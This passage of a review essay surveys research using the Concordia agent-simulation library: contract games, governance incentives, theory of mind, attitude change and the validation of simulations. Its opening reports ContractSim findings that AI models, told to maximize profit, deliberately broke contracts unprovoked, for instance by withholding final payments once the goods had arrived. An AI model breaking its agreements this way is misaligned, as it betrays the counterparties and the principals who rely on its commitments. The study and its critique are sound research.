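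Against a player that kept the contract as long as they did, the models broke it unprovoked in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and the role. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, used their recorded reasoning to classify the first breach in each game as deliberate, a failure of planning or a misreading of the contract.

| Model | Games breached as customer | Of these, deliberate | Games breached as caterer | Of these, deliberate |
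|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |

The shares exclude breaches without usable reasoning, which made up 63 of the 162 breaches by GPT-5.6-Sol as customer. Even so, the range of 16 to 90 percent clearly covers different kinds of conduct. Gemini as caterer mostly ran out of ingredients or cash while trying to comply. Claude as caterer usually stopped on purpose, in one published case because the remaining payments didn't cover the cost of the food.

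GPT-5.6-Sol typically paid on time until all the meals had arrived, then withheld the final payment. It complied in 83 percent of the weeks before its partner broke the agreement, almost exactly five payments out of six. This earned it an average of $366, compared with $344 for a conditional complier in the same role.

The prompts told the models to maximize their own utility or profit, and the models knew that the game would end without penalties. Breaking the contract was often the best way to follow those instructions. Sajja and Zimmermann reply that a party known to keep its agreements can get deals that others can't, which makes commitment rational in the long run. That is a good argument about markets, but these games had no long run. The results do show that the models don't treat a contract as binding by default when told to maximize profit, an instruction that plenty of businesses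 will give them.

The researchers tried instructing the model not to break the contract first and warning it that a breach might lose it future business with the same partner. Unprovoked breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. With both additions to the prompt, customers' utility fell toward that of the conditional complier, and caterers' utility ended up well below it. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that AI agents will need real institutional incentives, since their owners would profit from leaving such instructions out. The experiment supports the point about profit, but it didn't test an institution, because the future business existed only in the prompt.

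The story around the contract also affected breach rates, so any single rate partly reflects the wording of the test. The researchers recast the harshest environment from catering to hotel cleaning and to AI hosting, keeping the structure and scaling up the sums of money. Across both roles and all types of partner, Claude's rate of unprovoked breaches rose from 32 percent in catering to 57 percent in AI hosting, while Gemini's barely changed.

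### What ContractSim kept of Concordia

ContractSim creates its agents in Concordia but changes how their memories enter the prompt. It keeps one continuous conversation per agent and adds each new observation to the end, rather than rebuilding the prompt each time from a limited store of recent observations. Because the beginning never changes, the companies that host the models can reuse their earlier processing of it. The agent's full history also stays in the prompt, so an early payment can't be left out because a search missed it. Before each decision, ContractSim still retrieves the five observations most relevant to the request.

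As in the Virginia Tech epidemic model, ordinary code determines the results of each agent's choices. The agents submit payments and orders as whole numbers in a fixed format, and the code calculates spoilage, deliveries and balances. The researchers can therefore tell exactly who broke a contract and when. However, the design leaves out much of what makes Concordia different from other agent software.

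### Why the two studies don't show a trend

The evidence doesn't support reading the contest and ContractSim as a trend from weak models that couldn't cooperate in 2024 to strong ones that chose not to in 2026. The contest varied the scaffold and held the model fixed, while ContractSim varied the model and held the scaffold fixed. They also used different measures: a contest score measures how much an agent earned in groups of other language-model agents, and a breach rate counts broken terms in a two-party game against a program. The same agent could therefore score well on one and badly on the other.

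Running the same test on both generations of models would settle the question. The contest's scenarios are still available in version 1.8.9 of Concordia, and Smith and colleagues have released the entrants' code. Someone could run Claude Opus 5 in the 2024 scaffolds to see whether the scores rise, or test Gemma 2 9B on a catering contract.

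## Simulations in economics, psychology and public health

Unlike the contest and ContractSim, research in economics, psychology and public health usually needs agents that resemble people, because its aim is to draw conclusions about people. Researchers can use Concordia to cheaply simulate participants for experiments that would be slow or unethical with real ones.

### Building houses under three kinds of government

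Dizaji (2024), of AutocurriculaLab in Tehran, compared Concordia with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*. Dizaji wanted to find out which form of government gives people the most reason to build houses themselves rather than trade finished houses or building skills.

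Both simulated worlds have six agents, who trade wood, stone and iron. Any two of these materials make a house. Three of the agents are experts, who can sell either houses or building skills to the three novices. A central planner sets taxes, which pay for increasing the supply of materials. In Concordia, the game master plays the planner.

The governments differ in who decides which materials get the money. Under the "Full-Libertarian" system, each agent directs its own taxes. Under the "Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian" system, the agents vote and the planner spends the money accordingly. Under the "Full-Utilitarian" system, the planner decides alone.

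For the learning agents, Dizaji adapted the AI-Economist, an existing simulator of taxation. The ratio of houses these agents built to the houses and skills they traded was highest under the government that counts votes. In Concordia, Dizaji ran each government twice, once with a game master that pursued equality and once with one that pursued productivity. Under the equality aim, agents in the Full-Utilitarian system built slightly more houses and traded slightly more skills than agents in the other systems. Under the productivity aim, agents in the Full-Libertarian system did more of every activity. The voting government did not come first under either aim.

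The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Dizaji used ratios for the learning agents and counts for Concordia. For example, a hypothetical town that builds 12 houses and trades 4 has a ratio of 3, while one that builds 20 and trades 20 has a ratio of 1, despite building more. The two methods gave different results for which government encourages building, but Dizaji concludes that both sets of agents were "somewhat able" to grasp the rules of their world and plan accordingly.

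Dizaji ran each Concordia setting once and reports one hallucination in the results. Dizaji calls the work exploratory and asks for more runs. More runs might not make the two methods' results agree, because the learning agents maximize reward, while the Concordia agents choose actions by answering March and Olsen's three questions.

### A broken window handle

In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) of the University of Pisa tested whether Concordia agents have theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and intentions. For example, whether "Can you open the window?" is a request or a question depends on what the speaker knows and wants, and the listener has to work that out.

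The researchers ran 200 short simulations, each with two characters. Each simulation ended with a remark that the listener could take literally or otherwise, such as an indirect request, a threat or an ironic comment. The listener then chose one of four actions. In one scenario, a window's handle was broken, and the researchers varied who knew this.

| Version | Speaker knows | Listener knows | Listener also knows what the speaker believes | Expected response |
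|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 2 | yes | no | no | Try to open it |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | As in version 1 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | Treat it as a real question: can it be opened despite the handle? |

The agents often chose the wrong action in all five versions and for all types of remark, and telling the listener what the speaker believed didn't reliably improve accuracy. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that the model does not reason about beliefs, and that its success on earlier tests may have come from familiar patterns in its training data.

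The window scenario doesn't support a conclusion that strong. In the first three versions, listeners need only their own knowledge. Anyone who knows that the handle is broken should say so, and anyone who doesn't should try the window. An agent that fails here may not be using its own memories, which is a more basic problem than misjudging what someone else is thinking. The results also don't include the model's answers to the same questions outside Concordia, so it's unclear which errors come from the model and which come from the library.

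The game master made mistakes too. After each action, it summarized what had happened and then generated the effects on both characters. In one case, an agent believed that someone had noticed his sister, but the game master's summary left this out, and the effects it generated no longer fitted the story. When Lombardi and Lenci had the model rate how well such effects fitted the situation, on a scale from 1 to 5, no average was higher than 2.11. Two human annotators checked the ratings, which makes them more credible because models are unreliable at grading their own work. Anyone running Concordia therefore faces the risk that a belief in an agent's memory can be lost from the simulation when the game master summarizes events.

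The abstract attributes these failures to GPT-4, but the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, the same small model that simulated the Storhampton voters. The experiments provide little evidence about current models.

### Rebuilding theories of attitude change

The most ambitious psychology study, *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), turned three rival theories into working agents. It does not count as outside use, because five of its six authors list DeepMind as an affiliation and also co-wrote the original Concordia paper. The sixth, Dean Mobbs, is at Caltech. The study is still the most careful attempt so far to explain what a Concordia simulation can contribute to psychology.

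The theories explain why people change their minds to fit what they have done. In a 1959 experiment, participants did a tedious task and then told the next person it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 to say this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. Leon Festinger argued that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict. Unlike $20, $1 was not a good reason to lie, so the participants who received it reduced their discomfort by deciding that the task was fairly enjoyable. Elliot Aronson thought this happens only when the conflict threatens people's view of themselves as moral or competent. Daryl Bem thought people work out their attitudes by observing their own behavior, without needing to feel any discomfort.

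Each theory became a different sequence of components. The Festinger agent lists its attitudes and beliefs, compares them with its recent behavior and looks for contradictions. If it finds an important one, it generates three ways to resolve it, picks the most plausible and stores the result as a thought. The Aronson agent does the same but considers only threats to its self-image. The Bem agent skips the search for conflict and answers March and Olsen's three questions. A fourth agent, the control, has no theory built in.

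Matyas and colleagues put these agents through three experiments. The first was the 1959 experiment, with the payments raised to $5 and $200. In the second, participants rate consumer goods, choose one to take home and rate them all again. In the third, participants expect to eat a dead earthworm, wait ten minutes and then learn that they may measure it instead. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, and each condition had 50 simulations.

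| Measure | People in the original study | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating of the chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Change in rating of the chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of the dull task (−5 to 5), small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of the dull task (−5 to 5), large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
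| Ate the worm after expecting to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm with a free choice from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The agents based on the three theories all reproduced the main pattern in each experiment, and the control agent did not. The three agents matched the 1959 study less well on a second question, about willingness to take part in a similar experiment. The original participants were more willing after the small payment than after the large one. The Festinger agent showed a small difference in the same direction, but the Aronson and Bem agents tended in the opposite direction.

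### What the researchers had to stabilize

Matyas and colleagues had to adjust the agents and the simulated laboratory before each theory produced the known effects. They call this process stabilization.

In the consumer experiment, agents often preferred a cheap item because they distrusted technology companies or disapproved of consumerism. The researchers redefined "desirability" as "net usefulness" and gave every agent a memory of having no ethical concerns about the study. In the dull task, turning pegs on a board, some agents treated the work as meditation and enjoyed it, so the researchers added a memory of finding it tedious. Many agents also helped the stressed experimenter out of kindness, whatever the pay, until the researchers told them that $5 was very little and $200 very generous.

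The worm caused the most trouble. Agents objected on grounds of animal welfare and research ethics, and some saw worms as a source of protein. This was partly because the opening scene placed every participant in a library, which seems to have made them think like academics. Letting each agent start somewhere that suited its character reduced the problem.

Another test distinguished the theories. In studies, people who first write about an important personal value tend to change their attitudes less. In the simulation, the writing initially made agents change their attitudes more, because it reminded them of principles that the experiment then violated. After more adjustments, the Aronson agent changed its attitude less whichever value it wrote about. The Festinger and Bem agents did so only when the value helped to justify the task, so the researchers chose suitable values for them, such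 as helpfulness.

Because of this tuning, the close match with the original results is weak evidence for any of the theories. The Festinger agent's prompt even includes the claim that people usually rationalize what they have done rather than reverse it, which is close to the effect the researchers wanted to reproduce. The control agent provides better evidence. It did not show the effects in the same adjusted experiments, so the adjustments alone did not produce them.

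### A vaccine template without a finding

Public health has a ready-made Concordia tool but no clear example of a result yet. The United Nations University's *Democratizing Generative Agent-Based Simulation for Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) introduces the Concordia Simulation Builder, which removes an obstacle for researchers who don't program by replacing 350 to 1,300 lines of Python with web forms. According to the tool's documentation, even the standard examples run to 1,100 lines or more.

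One of its 38 templates is a study of vaccine hesitancy. Users can give agents cognitive biases, such as trusting only information that confirms what they already believe, or loyalty to a group that distrusts health authorities. Another component draws on the theory of planned behavior, in which decisions depend on a person's attitude, social pressure and sense of control. The template includes research questions, such as which messages best overcome hesitancy, but no answers.

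If a user of the template specifies in the form that an agent distrusts outsiders, the agent's distrust of a health official is an input rather than a discovery. The builder can repeat a simulation many times, but according to the United Nations University documentation, its automatic sweeps vary only the number of steps and the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. A researcher comparing two health messages would therefore have to set up each one separately. The software can reconstruct a variable such as trust by having a language model read the finished log, but this is less reliable than recording the variable during the run.

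The developer, Ng Chong, presented the accompanying paper on the web interface, *Democratizing AI Social Simulation*, at the SIMULTECH 2026 conference in Porto. The United Nations University has also released nine completed sample runs with analysis reports written by AI. These runs demonstrate the software but are no substitute for a health study. A brief search found no health study that used Concordia and reported results, though one may exist.

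VacSim, a simulation of vaccine hesitancy with 100 agents, does have results, but Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) built it on their own framework, not on Concordia. Their paper, *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, does not mention Concordia in its text or references. The agents have demographic profiles based on a large American survey. Each simulated week, they read news, posts and a vaccination policy, write a post, and state how likely they are to get vaccinated.

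Hou and colleagues compared their simulation with real data, as the template's users would also need to do. They first tuned each language model so that its agents began near the real level of hesitancy, 45 percent. GPT-4o mini still missed by more than 20 percentage points. With Llama 3.1, the closest of several simulated policies followed the real trend over 35 weeks with an average error of 2.82 percent. This match is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the starting level, and picking the closest of several curves makes any model look better. They say the simulation is not meant as definitive policy guidance.

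### Why plausible behavior is weak evidence

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review by two researchers at the University of Amsterdam, examined how 35 studies checked their simulations. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective judgments, such as whether the behavior looked believable, and 15 of them used nothing else.

The review objects that believable output can't show that a simulation works the way people do, because language models are very good at producing believable text. Human raters struggle to tell generated conversations from real ones, even where statistical comparisons find clear differences. An agent may also be repeating what the language model read in training, as may have happened with COVID-19 in the epidemic model. The review calls this problem data leakage. Some researchers ask a language model to judge the result, which adds the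 model's biases to the evaluation.

The review proposes that researchers should, at minimum, test the behavior their model is supposed to explain, compare it with human data and report several runs. Dizaji's Concordia simulations have no human data and only one run per setting. The attitude-change study has human benchmarks and many runs, but the researchers tuned their agents to those benchmarks. Data leakage is also a concern there, since Gemma 2 was probably trained on descriptions of Festinger's famous experiment. The control agent's failure makes simple recall less likely, though the theory-based prompts might have helped the model recognize what was expected.

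Most of the studies in the review relied on a single run, as the Storhampton election simulation did for each condition. Cost is one reason. The review estimates that a modest run with 100 agents costs $5 on GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model in 2025, and $100 on the full GPT-4.1. Varying two settings with ten values each and repeating every combination ten times takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. The review gives half a million dollars for the larger model, which doesn't match its own prices.

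### Counting runs instead of agents

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, argue that a simulation with 100 interacting agents has a sample size of one rather than 100. Their paper cites Concordia, but the experiment doesn't run on it.

In one study, researchers created groups of eight agents from the same language model. The agents initially differed only in the private document each received about how to divide a budget. Some groups discussed the budget for 30 rounds, while others had no conversation. Before and after, every agent answered a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. In each of two scenarios, answers shifted more in the groups that talked, by about 0.9 points summed across five personality traits.

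Conversation may not be the main reason agents' answers shift. When agents spent the same number of rounds writing alone, their answers shifted by about 0.7 points more than those of agents who did nothing. The difference between talking and writing alone was small and statistically uncertain. There is therefore stronger evidence that agents change over a long run than that other agents cause the change.

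The statistical advice holds either way. Agents who share a conversation influence one another, so their answers may be correlated. For groups of $m$ agents with correlation $\rho$ between members of a group, the usual correction is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations between about −0.08 and 0.13. At the top of that range, eight agents have a design effect of about 1.9, so they provide as much information as about four independent agents. With the same correlation, a town of 100 agents would have a design effect of almost 14 and provide as much information as about seven independent agents. Several of the estimates were close to zero, so the loss will often be smaller, but researchers can't determine its size from a single run.

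Researchers can keep their averages but should calculate the uncertainty from separate runs. Matyas and colleagues already do this, using 50 simulations for each figure. Lombardi and Lenci also ran their 200 scenarios separately, although many are versions of the same story. Dizaji has one observation for each combination of government and aim, regardless of how many houses the six agents built.

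### Testing a theory without predicting people

A simulation can test whether a theory is coherent without predicting what real people will do, which is the best reply to the validation objection. A theory written in words can sound complete while leaving out a step it needs. Turning it into an agent exposes the gap, because the agent won't produce the effect until someone fills it. Matyas and colleagues describe their models as demonstrations of "mechanistic sufficiency", meaning that the mechanism they built is enough to produce the effect under stated conditions, though people might work differently.

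In the attitude-change study, stabilization showed, for instance, that Festinger's explanation of the 1959 result depends on participants who find a dull task dull and who care more about the payment than about helping the experimenter. Matyas and colleagues suggest that mid-century experimenters could take such attitudes for granted. That is plausible, but the simulation can't show whether this dependence comes from a hidden assumption of the theory or a peculiarity of Gemma 2. Repeating the work with other language models and testing the suspected assumptions on people would help.

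The reply doesn't work for the house-building study, because that study draws conclusions about how governments affect incentives, and its two methods favored different governments. Lombardi and Lenci don't need the reply, because they were testing the language model's abilities rather than using the model to explain people. They still have to show that their questions require theory of mind, and the window scenario only partly requires it.

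Even for the attitude-change study, sufficiency is a weak test if researchers can keep adjusting the simulation until it works, because a false theory might also pass. A stricter test would be to stabilize the agents on two of the experiments and then run the third without further changes.
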